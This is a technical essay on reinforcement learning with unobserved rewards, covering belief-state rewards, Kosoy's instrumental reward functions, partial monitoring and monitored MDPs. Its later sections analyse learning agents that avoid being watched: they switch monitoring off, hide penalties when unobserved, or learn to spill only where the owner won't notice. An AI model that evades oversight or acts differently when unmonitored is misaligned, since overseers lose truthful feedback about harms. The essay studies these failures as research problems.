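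A summary that keeps only what helps to predict observations can lose information about expected reward. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives an example in which an agent earns a reward for picking up a load at one end of a corridor and another for dropping it at the other end. The agent can observe whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. Its load never affects what it observes, so a summary that only predicts observations can leave the load out. An agent with that summary can't tell a visit to the loading end that earns a reward from one that doesn't. An agent with a belief state can, because it remembers where it has been and knows how loading works.

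The counter also shows that an optimal agent may contain very little. It does not contain the number −100 or any representation of a tiger. If someone replaced the prize with a second tiger, the counter would go on opening doors. Like the thermostat, it meets the dependence standard only when taken together with what created it, in this case the planner that calculated its policy.

### Is the agent rewarded for its beliefs?

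The formula for $\rho$ might seem suspicious because it computes a reward from the agent's beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". If so, the agent might get the most reward by deceiving itself.

They reply that the agent calculates its beliefs from a correct model of the world, so its belief state gives the true probability of each state. When it is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, the tiger is on the left 97% of the time. It also can't expect to make its beliefs more optimistic by choosing what to observe. Before it first listens, it is 50% confident that the tiger is on the left. Listening is equally likely to raise that to 85% or lower it to 15%, so its expected confidence is still 50%. Listening is useful because it helps the agent choose a door.

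This reply depends on the model being correct. Suppose the agent thinks that its hearing is 85% accurate when it is no better than chance. It will still open a door after a lead of two and expect to earn 6.7, but its true average will be −45. It won't see these losses. The only clue would be that pairs of hearings disagree half the time, when it expected them to disagree about a quarter of the time. An agent that never questions its model would not use that clue to correct it.

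Some agents are rewarded directly for their beliefs. Araya, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, consider problems where the aim is to reduce uncertainty. For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for being certain which side the tiger is on, and less for being unsure. No reward function on states can produce this when averaged over the agent's beliefs. It would have to give 1 when the tiger is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, so an agent with no idea where the tiger was would also get 1.

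So an agent can plan with beliefs without making beliefs its goal. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) makes the related point that some decision problems defined on beliefs don't give the best policy for any POMDP. One can test whether an agent's reward is about the world or about its own certainty by checking whether the reward for a belief state is just the average of the rewards for the states.

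### Replacing the hidden reward with an estimate

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* defines a more general version of $\rho$, which Kosoy calls the *perceived effective reward*. It is the expected value of the hidden reward, given everything the agent has done and observed. If $h$ is this history and $b_h$ is the belief state it leads to, then for an agent that knows its reward function:

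$$ER(h, a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s, a) \mid h] = \sum_s b_h(s)\, R(s, a)$$

(Kosoy's definition leaves out the action and also covers agents that are unsure of the reward function.) The agent can calculate this number at every step, even though it can't observe the reward. Suppose we now throw away the hidden reward and score the agent by its perceived effective reward instead. The expected return of every policy stays the same, for the following reasons:

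1. Take any policy, and consider all the possible occasions at step $t$ when the history is $h$ and the agent takes action $a$. The hidden state can differ between these occasions.
2. The agent chose $a$ using only $h$ and perhaps some random numbers. Its choice therefore carries no further information about the hidden state, and the state is $s$ on a fraction $b_h(s)$ of these occasions. This is true whichever policy the agent follows.
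3. The average hidden reward on these occasions is therefore $\sum_s b_h(s) R(s, a)$, which is $ER(h, a)$. If we replace every one of the hidden rewards with their average, the average doesn't change.
4. The same holds for every other history and action. Averaging over all of them, with the probabilities that the policy $\pi$ gives them, we get $\mathbb{E}_\pi[ER(h_t, a_t)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(s_t, a_t)]$.
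5. Multiplying both sides by $\gamma^t$ and adding up the steps gives the same expected return:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t ER(h_t, a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The equality also holds for bad policies. Consider an agent that always listens exactly twice before it opens a door. If the hearings agree, it opens the other door, and if they disagree, it picks a door at random. The hearings agree 74.5% of the time, when its perceived effective reward for opening is about 6.7. The other 25.5% of the time, it is −45. The average is −6.5. The hidden payoff is never 6.7 or −45, only +10 or −100. But the agent opens the right door 85% of the time, so the average hidden payoff is also 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. (Listening a second time gains this agent nothing, because it doesn't listen again when the hearings disagree.)

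Every policy keeps its expected return, so the best policy stays the same. The replacement doesn't preserve regret, though, because regret compares the agent with one that knows the true environment. Kosoy also warns that the new reward function is more complicated than the old one, and Sinha and Mahajan note that tracking a belief state often takes more computation than the small computers inside robots can handle.

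An agent maximising its hidden reward will therefore behave in the same way as one maximising an unbiased estimate of that reward. Watching them play the tiger game, however long, wouldn't tell them apart. Their behaviour could differ only if the estimate were wrong or the agent could interfere with how it is made.

### When hiding the payoff changes the policy

Suppose someone tells the tiger agent what it earned each time it opens a door. The agent now learns where the tiger was, but the tiger has already moved at random. Each door is again 50% likely to hide the tiger, so the best policy doesn't change.

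Suppose the rules are changed so that the tiger stays where it is and the agent must open a door twice without listening. The first opening has an expected payoff of −45 whether or not the agent sees the result. If the agent sees the payoff, it knows where the tiger is and earns +10 on its second turn, for an expected total of −35. If it doesn't, it has no new information for its second choice, and its expected total is −90. It can open the same door twice and get either +20 or −200, or open each door once and get −90 for certain.

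An agent that sees its reward $r$ can use it in the belief update, by ruling out every state in which its action would have earned something else:

$$b'(s') \propto O(s', a, o) \sum_{s:\, R(s,a) = r} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

(The symbol $\propto$ means the agent still has to rescale the results so they add up to 1.) If the tiger stays put and the agent sees −100 after opening the left-hand door, the only possible state is "tiger on the left". If the tiger moves at random, $T$ spreads the probability evenly over both doors again, so seeing the reward makes no difference to the agent's belief.

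A reward that the agent sees is therefore both what the agent values and evidence about the hidden state. Hiding the reward removes only the evidence. The mauling is just as bad when the agent can't observe it, so the agent still has the same reason to avoid it.

How much the agent loses by not seeing the payoff depends on what it already knows. If it is 97% sure where the tiger is before its two openings, its expected total is about 16.7 when it can see the first payoff and 13.4 when it can't. That is a loss of 3.3, compared with 55 when it starts with no idea where the tiger is. It would lose nothing if its other observations already revealed the payoff, or if no later decision depended on what the payoff revealed.

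Hiding the payoff can also change what the agent does first. Suppose the tiger stays put and the agent has six turns. On each turn it can open a door or walk away for 0, but it can't listen. If it sees its payoffs, it should open a door at once. It expects to lose 45 on the first turn, but it will then know where the tiger is and can gain 10 on each of the other five, for an expected total of +5. If it doesn't see its payoffs, every opening has an expected payoff of −45, so it should walk away six times. Both agents have the same reward function, though someone watching the second might conclude that it had no interest in the prize.

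An agent that plans perfectly can never gain from having its payoff hidden, because it could always ignore a payoff that it saw. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to hidden states. An agent that can't distinguish some states has fewer strategies to choose from, so its best result can't improve.

*Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Izadi and Precup, 2005) proposes a belief update that includes rewards, which the usual update ignores. In experiments on several standard problems, Izadi and Precup found that using the reward as evidence in this way could make planning faster and lead to better solutions.

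Sinha and Mahajan point out that research on *learning* in POMDPs implicitly counts the reward among the agent's observations, though the standard model leaves it out. An agent that does well under that assumption may do worse when its reward is hidden, even if its goal hasn't changed. This matters in practice because, as Baisero and Amato note, rewards are often available during training but not when the agent is in use.

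In an extreme case, an agent can never get evidence about its reward. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep someone alive, and which can stop an assassin's bullets only with its own body. Suppose its reward is 100 points if the person survives and zero otherwise. The robot thinks the person has a 90% chance of surviving if it steps in front of the bullets and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its expected reward is therefore 90 points if it steps in and 20 if it stays back, so it should step in, even though it will be destroyed before it can find out whether the person lived. To represent this, Kosoy suggests using many "dead" states that all produce the same observation but have different rewards. But then there is no longer any guarantee that the agent can learn what it needs to know. The robot must have the right probabilities before the assassin fires, because it can't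 correct them afterward.

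## Checking whether any observation bears on the reward

Alice could look for evidence about her reward, but the destroyed bodyguard robot can't. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy calls unobserved rewards "imperceptible" and undetectable ones "unobservable". An agent may have plenty of ways to investigate a reward it never sees, so "unobserved" does not mean "unobservable".

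### Two buttons and a blank screen

Kosoy's two-button example has three states: a starting state worth 0.5, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. At every step the agent presses one of two buttons. One always leads to the good state and the other to the bad state. The agent knows all of this except which button is which. Whatever it presses, it sees the same blank screen.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.9. An agent that knew which button was good would press it every time, earning 0.5 at the start and 1 at every later step:

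$$0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 0.5 + \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 9.5$$

An agent that thinks the two possibilities are equally likely expects 0.5 from every press, so its expected return is 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 whatever it does.

An agent that is 70% sure the right-hand button is the good one presses right every time and expects 0.5 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.8. It will actually get 9.5 if it is right about the button and 0.5 if it is wrong. The 6.8 is the average of these, weighted by the agent's own probabilities. The blank screen never changes those probabilities, so after a million presses the agent will still be 70% sure.

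The expected return is well defined here because it is an average over the agent's hypotheses. Any agent with a prior and a reward function can calculate it and use it to rank policies, even if the agent never learns anything. But compared with an agent that knows which button is good, the 70% agent has an expected regret of 9.5 − 6.8 = 2.7, and the agent with even odds has an expected regret of 4.5.

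If the screen showed the reward, the agent would learn how to get it from a single press. The 70% agent would then lose only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 on average, because its first press might be wrong. The gap widens if the agent cares more about the future. With a discount rate of 0.99, the agent that sees its reward still loses only about 0.3, while the agent with the blank screen loses 29.7. An agent that is learning should lose less and less per step, but the agent with the blank screen loses 0.3 per press on average for as long as it runs.

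Scoring the agent by its perceived effective reward hides this regret. For the agent with even odds, the perceived effective reward is 0.5 at every step whatever it presses, so no policy could score higher.

### Pursuing a reward or acting on a prior

The 70% agent's goal helps to select its action, as it did for the agent that was 90% sure of the left-hand button. This is a reason to think that the 70% agent pursues the good state and isn't only acting out a belief that somebody gave it.

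A more awkward problem is that agents with opposite goals can act the same way. A second agent might want to reach the *bad* state and be 70% sure that the left-hand button leads to the good one. It would also press right every time, because it thinks that button probably leads to the bad state. If the screen showed which state they were in, both agents would soon learn which button was which and start pressing different ones. With a blank screen, both will keep pressing right forever, as will a third agent that just has a habit of doing so.

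The dependence standard is hard to apply here, because no message can reach an agent that only ever sees a blank screen. If an experimenter added a channel with true information about the buttons, the reward would no longer be undetectable. The experimenter could still change the agent's prior directly, or build copies with different priors. If a copy that is 30% sure the right-hand button leads to the reward presses left, that is evidence that the agents choose buttons because of where they think the buttons lead.

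Another test is how much the agent would give up to learn which button is good, if it could. Knowing this would raise the first agent's expected return from 6.8 to 9.5, so that agent should be willing to give up as much as 2.7. The agent that wants to reach the bad state should be willing to give up the same amount, but the two would then press different buttons. The agent with the habit would have no reason to give up anything.

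The 70% agent can therefore count as pursuing its reward, provided that its prior and its reward function are separate parts of it and changing either could change which button it presses. This doesn't mean it will get the reward. If its designer chose 70% because seven in ten of these machines have the good button on the right, it will succeed more often than not, but if the designer made the number up, any success is luck. Anyone predicting what such a system will achieve needs to know where its prior came from, because experience will never correct it.

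### Rewards defined by what the agent could find out

Kosoy thinks the trouble comes from giving different rewards to states that don't differ in any observable way. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would be the same whether or not the monster existed. Kosoy proposes attaching rewards to what the agent could observe by interacting with its environment, rather than to labels like "good state".

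Kosoy defines an *instrumental state*, which specifies the probability of everything the agent might observe, for every way it might act from now on. If two hidden states give the same probabilities whatever the agent does, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the two-button example, all three states produce blank screens forever, so they are a single instrumental state, and the agent can't be rewarded more for being in one than in another.

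An *instrumental reward function* assigns a number to each instrumental state, and Kosoy gives two definitions of it. On one definition, it is any such function that is *continuous* and *affine*. Continuous means, roughly, that if two instrumental states differ only in what the agent could observe in the very distant future, their rewards are almost the same. Affine means that the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards:

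$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\mu') = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\mu')$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are instrumental states, and $p\mu + (1-p)\mu'$ is the situation of an agent that faces $\mu$ with probability $p$ and $\mu'$ otherwise.

The affine condition rules out some rewards that look harmless. Suppose an agent has two buttons and a lamp, and can press only one button, once. If a coin toss decides whether the lamp is wired to both buttons or to neither, the lamp has a 50% chance of lighting whichever button the agent presses. The same is true if the coin decides whether the lamp is wired to the left button only or to the right button only, so the two cases are the same instrumental state. But if the agent got a reward of 1 when the buttons were wired alike and 0 when they weren't, its expected reward would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. No affine function of the instrumental state can have two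 values at the same state. If the agent could press both buttons, it could find out whether they were wired alike, and this reward would be allowed.

The other definition uses experiments. An experiment is a policy $\pi$ that is certain to stop eventually, whatever the environment is like. When it stops, a rule $r$ gives a score to the history $h$ of what the agent has done and seen. (The scores have to stay within fixed limits.) The reward is the expected score:

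$$R(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}[r(h)]$$

The reward depends on what the experiment would show, on average, if the agent carried it out, so the agent can get the reward without carrying it out.

Kosoy proves that the two definitions are equivalent. The expected result of an experiment is affine because, if the agent faces one environment with probability $p$ and another otherwise, its expected score is the corresponding average of the scores it would expect in each. It is continuous because the experiment has to stop, so what would happen very far in the future can rarely affect the score.

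In the other direction, Kosoy starts with a continuous, affine reward function and constructs an experiment that measures it. A short experiment can give a rough estimate of the reward, and longer ones can measure progressively smaller corrections to that estimate. The agent picks one of these experiments at random, favoring those that measure larger corrections, and scales up the result to account for the experiments it didn't run. The average result is exactly the reward, though a single result may be far from it. If the reward is between 0 and 1, a single result can range from −2 to 2.

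For every instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began, though the reward may have changed by the time it ends. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants there to be paperclips. Clippy has a closed box with levers on the outside, which control mechanical arms that can bend scrap metal into paperclips. The box makes noises that give some idea of what is happening inside. It also has a window with a shutter, but opening the shutter makes the arms thrash and ruin whatever they have made. Clippy can try some levers and occasionally open the shutter to see how well they worked, but for the paperclips to last, it has to keep the shutter closed and not see them.

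An agent that can observe everything except its reward may still be unable to work out what the reward is. Kosoy describes a robot that sorts solid gold and solid silver balls by weight. It can see where each ball is and what it is made of, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it can't tell whether it has sorted the balls correctly until it weighs some.

### Rewards that depend on the past

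Kosoy also considers *semi-instrumental* reward functions, which can depend on the agent's history as well as on its instrumental state. An agent can still estimate such a reward by experiment, but only if it remembers its history.

This extra freedom makes it possible to find a reward that fits any behaviour. Suppose the two-button agent repeatedly presses left, left, right. We can define a reward of 1 for each press that continues this pattern and 0 for any other press. The agent's policy is then optimal under every prior, because the reward doesn't depend on anything the agent is unsure about. We could do the same for a policy that looked completely random. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, but a reward fitted to the pattern is worse in one way, because it makes the pattern look like something the agent is uniquely good at achieving.

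Kosoy concludes that semi-instrumental rewards can't distinguish intelligent behaviour from unintelligent behaviour without further assumptions. He suggests that instrumental rewards are a better model of goal-directed behaviour because they depend only on the state of the environment. That seems right, but constant rewards are also instrumental, so we would still have to exclude them. Suppose also that the machine kept a log of every press, and the agent could look it up. A reward for the log containing "left, left, right" would depend only on the state of the environment, so it would be instrumental. The restriction therefore excludes rewards for past actions only if the agent can no longer find any trace of those actions.

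### The price of information

If an agent has to run experiments to find out about its reward, it loses some reward while running them. *Partial monitoring*, a branch of learning theory, studies how much reward it loses in simple repeated games. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment produces an outcome, and these determine the learner's loss and feedback. The learner knows these rules from the start but never sees its loss. Its regret is how much more it loses than it would have by always choosing the best single action.

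*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a simplified spam filter. For each email, the filter can guess "spam" or "not spam". It loses 1 if it guesses wrong and 0 if right, but doesn't find out which. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a fixed loss and reveals whether the email was spam. The table shows how the filter's regret grows over $T$ emails if it uses the best possible strategy and the emails are as unhelpful as possible. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only the approximate scale.

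| Cost of answering "don't know" | Type of game | Growth of regret | Scale after a million emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| More than 0, up to 0.5 | Easy | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 |
| More than 0.5 | Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| The filter can't give this answer | Hopeless | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

The change at 0.5 happens because a filter that knew what fraction of the email was spam would never lose more than 0.5 per guess on average. If answering "don't know" loses 0.3 and about half the emails are spam, it is the best answer, and the filter gets its information without extra loss. If "don't know" loses 0.8, getting information always adds to the loss. Suppose the filter gives this answer $K$ times. This adds a loss on the order of $K$ and leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{K}$ in its estimate of the fraction of email that is spam. Over $T$ emails, that error can add a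 loss of about $T/\sqrt{K}$. The two losses balance when $K$ is about $T^{2/3}$, so with a million emails the filter should answer "don't know" roughly 10,000 times.

Without the "don't know" answer, the filter is in the same position as the two-button agent. It has two options, one of them is better, and it gets the same feedback for both.

Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, show that these four rates are the only ones possible for a very wide range of games with finitely many actions and outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári later extended this to every such game, and *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) finds the same four types in games where the losses depend linearly on unknown parameters. A game is trivial if a single action is always best. Otherwise, its type depends on whether the learner can use its feedback to estimate the *difference*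 in loss between any two actions that might be best. The game is hopeless if it can't, and otherwise easy or hard depending on which actions the learner must take to get the estimate. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) explains that in an easy game the learner only needs observations from actions that are at least as good as the two it is comparing.

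Setting prices is a hard game. In Bartók and colleagues' version, a seller names a price and learns only whether the customer bought the product, not how much more they would have paid. If the possible prices are £1, £2 and £3, the seller also has to try £2 to compare £1 with £3, even if £2 is worse than either.

A game can be hopeless even when the learner gets quite a lot of feedback. Bartók and colleagues describe one with two actions and six outcomes. The first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, depending on the outcome, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The learner sees which outcome occurred, except that it can't tell the fifth from the sixth. The second action is better in both of those cases, but by different amounts, which can change which action is better on average. Suppose the first outcome happens 45% of the time, and the rest of the time the learner sees "fifth or sixth".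 If it is always the fifth, the first action loses 3.2 on average and the second loses 3.8. If it is always the sixth, the first action loses 3.75 and the second loses 3.25. The best action therefore depends on a difference the learner can't observe.

An agent can learn to get a reward it doesn't observe only if it can determine from its observations which of its options is better. Finding an observation that is evidence about the reward is not enough to show this.

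Kosoy points out that games like these don't have a changing state, so they leave out much of what an agent in the world has to deal with. Kosoy therefore works out a limit on regret for agents whose actions do change the state. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then stops to run an experiment on its reward. It repeats this with its updated beliefs. As the discount rate $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent's average regret per step is at most:

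$$C\,\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_{\text{MB}} + 1)(D_{\text{RVO}} + 1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

$C$ is a constant and $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest time the experiment is expected to take. The two $D$ terms measure how complicated the set of possible reward functions is. $\tau$ is how much more the agent can earn by starting in the best state instead of the worst. It has to be finite, which means there are no *traps*, or mistakes the agent can never recover from.

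An agent with a discount rate of $\gamma$ looks ahead about $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If we ignore the logarithm and the other terms, its average regret is at most about $1/\sqrt[3]{N}$ per step, or $N^{2/3}$ in total, which matches the rate for hard games. Kosoy's limit for visible rewards shrinks faster, like $1/\sqrt{N}$. For an agent that looks a million steps ahead, the two limits are about 0.01 and 0.001 per step. The two-button agent's regret per step doesn't shrink at all, however far ahead it looks.

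Kosoy's result sets only an upper limit, so an agent might learn faster in some of these problems, as the spam filter does when answering "don't know" carries only a small penalty. The result also applies only to agents that see the state but not the reward, like the robot with the gold and silver balls. Kosoy warns that a second term, which disappears faster as $\gamma$ approaches 1, could still be large in practice if there are very many states.

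*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) studies hidden rewards in a more general setting. It shows that finding how much data a single agent needs when its rewards are hidden is equivalent to finding how much several agents need, when they can see their rewards, to find an equilibrium (a set of choices that none of them would gain by changing). It also proves that no reasonable measure of complexity can close the gap between its upper and lower limits on the data needed. These problems may therefore have no classification as neat as the one for partial monitoring.

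### Caring about what happens after one's own destruction

Kosoy uses the bodyguard robot as an objection to instrumental reward functions. In Kosoy's framework, the agent keeps acting and observing forever, so the framework needs a way to represent its destruction. A simple way is to give a destroyed agent a special "dead" observation at every step from then on. But then all the futures in which the robot is destroyed look the same to it. They are a single instrumental state, so they must all have the same reward, whether or not the person it was guarding survived.

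This makes the robot's decision senseless. Staying back is still worth 20 points, but stepping in is now worth whatever number we give to being dead, instead of 90. If that number is 50, the robot should step in even if its body can't stop the bullets. If it is 10, the robot should stay back even if stepping in is certain to save the person.

The same problem would arise for the woman who left her house to her nephew, and she clearly wanted him to have it. So "instrumental" is too strict a condition on what an agent can pursue, though it may still be a good condition on what it can learn to get. The bodyguard's reward also differs from one that depends on the Flying Spaghetti Monster, because other people can see whether the person survived. The robot's estimate of 90% could be based on good evidence, such as tests of how well its armour stops bullets, whereas the two-button agent could never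 have had any evidence about which button was good.

Kosoy considers several ways to deal with this problem, including treating the destroyed agent as a "ghost" that can still see the world but can't affect it. An AI system that watches a room through a camera might come to think this way by itself, if it assumed that the simplest continuation of its video was more video of the same room. The robot could then prefer futures in which its ghost would see the person alive. Kosoy thinks this approach is very fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

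The solution with many different "dead" states lets the robot make the right choice, but only by allowing undetectable rewards again. We can then require only that the agent choose the best policy given its prior. Kosoy argues that this requirement is too weak, because it guarantees nothing about how the agent will do in any particular environment, and also too strong, because finding the best policy would take an impractical amount of computation.

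Kosoy's most promising suggestion is *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can hand decisions over to an advisor. Being destroyed is a trap, so the agent can't safely learn about it by trial and error, but it can learn to avoid the traps the advisor knows about. The reward could then depend on anything after the agent's death, as long as it was instrumental while the agent was alive and the agent had a safe way to estimate it. The agent would act on the advisor's beliefs about when the agent should sacrifice itself. Kosoy thinks one could probably prove that such an agent can learn, but leaves the proof to future work.

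An agent of this kind would also help to shut itself down if that was what its advisor did when taking over. Kosoy speculates that human self-sacrifice might work similarly, with other people as the advisor. This could explain why someone would die for their family or for the greater good, but not why humanity as a whole would sacrifice itself, because nobody would be left to give the advice.

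## Learning when rewards are shown only some of the time

Unlike the destroyed bodyguard, the household robot sees some of its rewards, because its owner is sometimes home to react to what it does. It could learn on those occasions that spills lose points, then stay careful when nobody is there. Whether it does depends on how its learning algorithm treats the rewards it doesn't see, and the most obvious methods fail.

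### Paying to see a reward

In the simplest setting, the agent can pay a fixed price to see any reward as it arrives. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the reward for a treatment is how well the patient does, which takes an expensive test to measure. Patients recover or fail to recover whether or not anyone tests them, so the agent has to maximise the total reward, seen and unseen, minus the total price of looking.

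If the agent faces the same options in every round, its regret over $n$ rounds is:

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t)\Big]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best option, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $c$ is the amount deducted each time the agent looks at its reward. $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent looks in round $t$ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients and two drugs. One drug cures 60% of patients and the other cures 50%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks one at random for everyone, its expected regret is 50 cures. Suppose it instead tests the first 100 patients, half of them on each drug, and gives everyone else the drug that did better. It loses 5 cures on average by giving the worse drug to 50 people. It also has about a 16% chance of picking the wrong drug for the other 900, which loses 14 cures on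 average. If each test counts as a loss of 0.1 cures, the total is 10 + 5 + 14 = 29, less than the 50 from guessing. If each test counts as a loss of 0.5 cures, the total is 69, and testing only 20 patients would be better, with a total of about 43.

The best plan always puts the tests at the start. The agent learns nothing from an untested patient and then has fewer patients left who could benefit from later tests. So if a test isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile later either.

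Giving a drug with the test always earns $c$ less in that round than giving the same drug without it, so two standard methods of exploration fail. An *optimistic* agent assumes that an option it knows little about is as good as it could be, tries it, and corrects itself when it sees the result. But it expects the drug to work just as well without the test and to earn $c$ more, so it never tests anyone. *Thompson sampling* picks a hypothesis at random, according to the agent's beliefs, and acts as if it were true. The agent never tests under this method either, because it acts as if it already knows which hypothesis is true.

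An agent that only considers whether the next test would change its mind will also stop too early, because one more result rarely changes which drug looks better. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many tests in a row the second-best option would need to catch up with the best. Their agent keeps testing as long as the cost of that many tests is small enough compared with the regret it expects if it stops now. They present this as a rule of thumb, because calculating the exact value of a test is impractical in all but the smallest problems.

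When actions change the state, some rewards aren't worth observing, however small the penalty for doing so. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward for being in it couldn't improve anyone's play. By contrast, *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an environment that forks early, where every reward bears on the agent's first choice, so the agent should accept the penalty to observe all of them.

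### An environment and a monitor

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see a reward by asking, and every request carries the same penalty. But the household robot's request might fail because its owner is out or the sensor's battery is flat. To allow for this, Parisi and colleagues split the robot's world into two parts and call the result a *monitored Markov decision process*.

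The environment has states $s^e$, actions $a^e$ and rewards $r^e$, as in an ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own states $s^m$, actions $a^m$ and rewards $r^m$. For the robot, the monitor's state could include whether the owner is home, a monitor action could be calling her, and the monitor's reward could be −0.2 for bothering her. The agent sees both states and the monitor's reward. In place of the environment's reward, it sees:

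$$\hat{r}^e_t \sim M(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t)$$

This is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, which means that the monitor has shown no reward. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}(r^e_t + r^m_t)$$

This sum contains the environment's real rewards $r^e_t$, and $M$ does not appear in it, so a hidden reward counts as much as a visible one. A best policy therefore always exists, even if the monitor never shows a reward, though the agent may have no way to find it.

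One could do without the monitor and treat the owner's annoyance when she gets home as a delayed reward. But Parisi and colleagues point out that the water might dry before she returns, or the robot might learn to spill it only where she won't notice, and in either case the robot would receive no penalty for the spill.

A small example shows what can go wrong when the agent has to learn. An agent moves between three places, A, B and C. It gets −10 for going from B to A and +2 for coming back. Moving between B and C earns −1 in one direction and +1 in the other. The agent can ask to see its reward on any move without losing any reward. Its best long-run strategy is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0 per round trip.

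Now suppose the agent counts a missing reward as 0, and asks on the way from A to B but not on the way back. It sees +2 on the way there and records 0 on the way back, when it has really lost 10. It therefore believes the loop is worth +2, more than it could get by going to C, when the loop is really worth −8. After 100 round trips, it will have recorded a gain of 200 points but actually lost 800.

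This agent estimates the reward of going to A as −10 if it asks and 0 if it doesn't, and it picks the option with the higher estimate, so nobody has to design it to avoid being watched.

Monitors that alter rewards can also mislead the agent. Researchers often clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1. If a monitor does this, the agent sees the −10 as −1 and the +2 as +1, so both loops seem to be worth 0.

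### Five ways to treat a missing reward

Parisi and colleagues tested five treatments of missing rewards on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. (An episode also ends after 50 steps.) There are three versions of the task:

- *Simple*: the agent can ask to see its reward on any step, for 0.2.
- *Penalty*: asking works in the same way, but some cells cost the agent 10 points.
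- *Button*: the penalty cells are still there, but the agent can't ask. It turns monitoring on or off by bumping into a button on the wall of one cell, and pays 0.2 for every step while monitoring is on. Monitoring is on or off at random when the episode starts.

In the first two tasks, the best policy is to go to the goal, avoid any penalties and never ask. In the third, the agent should also turn monitoring off on the way if it is on.

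All five agents use versions of Q-learning, so each stores value estimates for its actions. Parisi and colleagues ran each agent 100 times on each task, and each agent settled on the same kind of policy every time.

| Treatment of a missing reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Pays to be monitored on reaching the goal | Walks over penalty cells unmonitored, then pays to be monitored at the goal | Turns monitoring on, ignoring penalty cells, then goes to the goal |
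| Skip the update | Pays for monitoring on every step | Pays for monitoring on every step | Leaves monitoring on if it is on; moves at random if it is off |
| Keep separate estimates for the two kinds of reward and add them | Best policy | Best policy | Gets stuck against a wall in the starting corner if monitoring is on |
| Keep separate estimates and choose the environment action first | Best policy | Best policy | Reaches the goal safely but never turns monitoring off |
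| Fill it in from a learned reward model | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

The agent that counts a missing reward as 0 fails even when there are no penalties to hide. It assigns a value of 0 to reaching the goal without observing the reward, so it gives up 0.2 to observe the reward of 1 and ends up with 0.8 when it could have had 1.

Assigning a different value to missing rewards doesn't help. If the agent counts a missing reward as −10, it asks for monitoring all the time. If it counts a missing reward as 1, it never goes to the goal, because it can count a reward of 1 on every step by wandering around unmonitored. In the button task, this agent avoids the penalty cells on its way to turn monitoring off, then walks over them once monitoring is off.

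If the agent skips the update when its reward is hidden, it learns only from rewards it has seen and learns nothing about how to act when it isn't monitored, because its estimates for unmonitored actions keep their initial values. If these are low, it comes to prefer monitored actions. If they start at 1, the highest reward available, it never asks for monitoring and moves at random.

The third agent fails because it adds the estimated values of two plans that it can't carry out together. Parisi and colleagues explain this with a simpler example. An agent can go left and get a reward of 1 from the environment, go right and get a reward of 1 from the monitor, or stay where it is. Going either way ends the episode. With a discount rate of 0.99, the environment estimate for staying is 0.99, because the agent could go left on the next step. The monitor estimate for staying is also 0.99, because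 the agent could go right. The sum for staying is 1.98, compared with 1 for going left or right, so the agent stays forever and gets nothing.

The fourth agent avoids this by first choosing the actions that are best for the environment's reward. But that reward gives it no reason to visit the button, so it keeps incurring a penalty for monitoring it no longer needs.

The fifth agent keeps a table of the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action. When a reward is missing, it uses that average instead. For example, after seeing a reward of −10 for stepping on a penalty cell while monitored, it also uses −10 when it steps there unmonitored.

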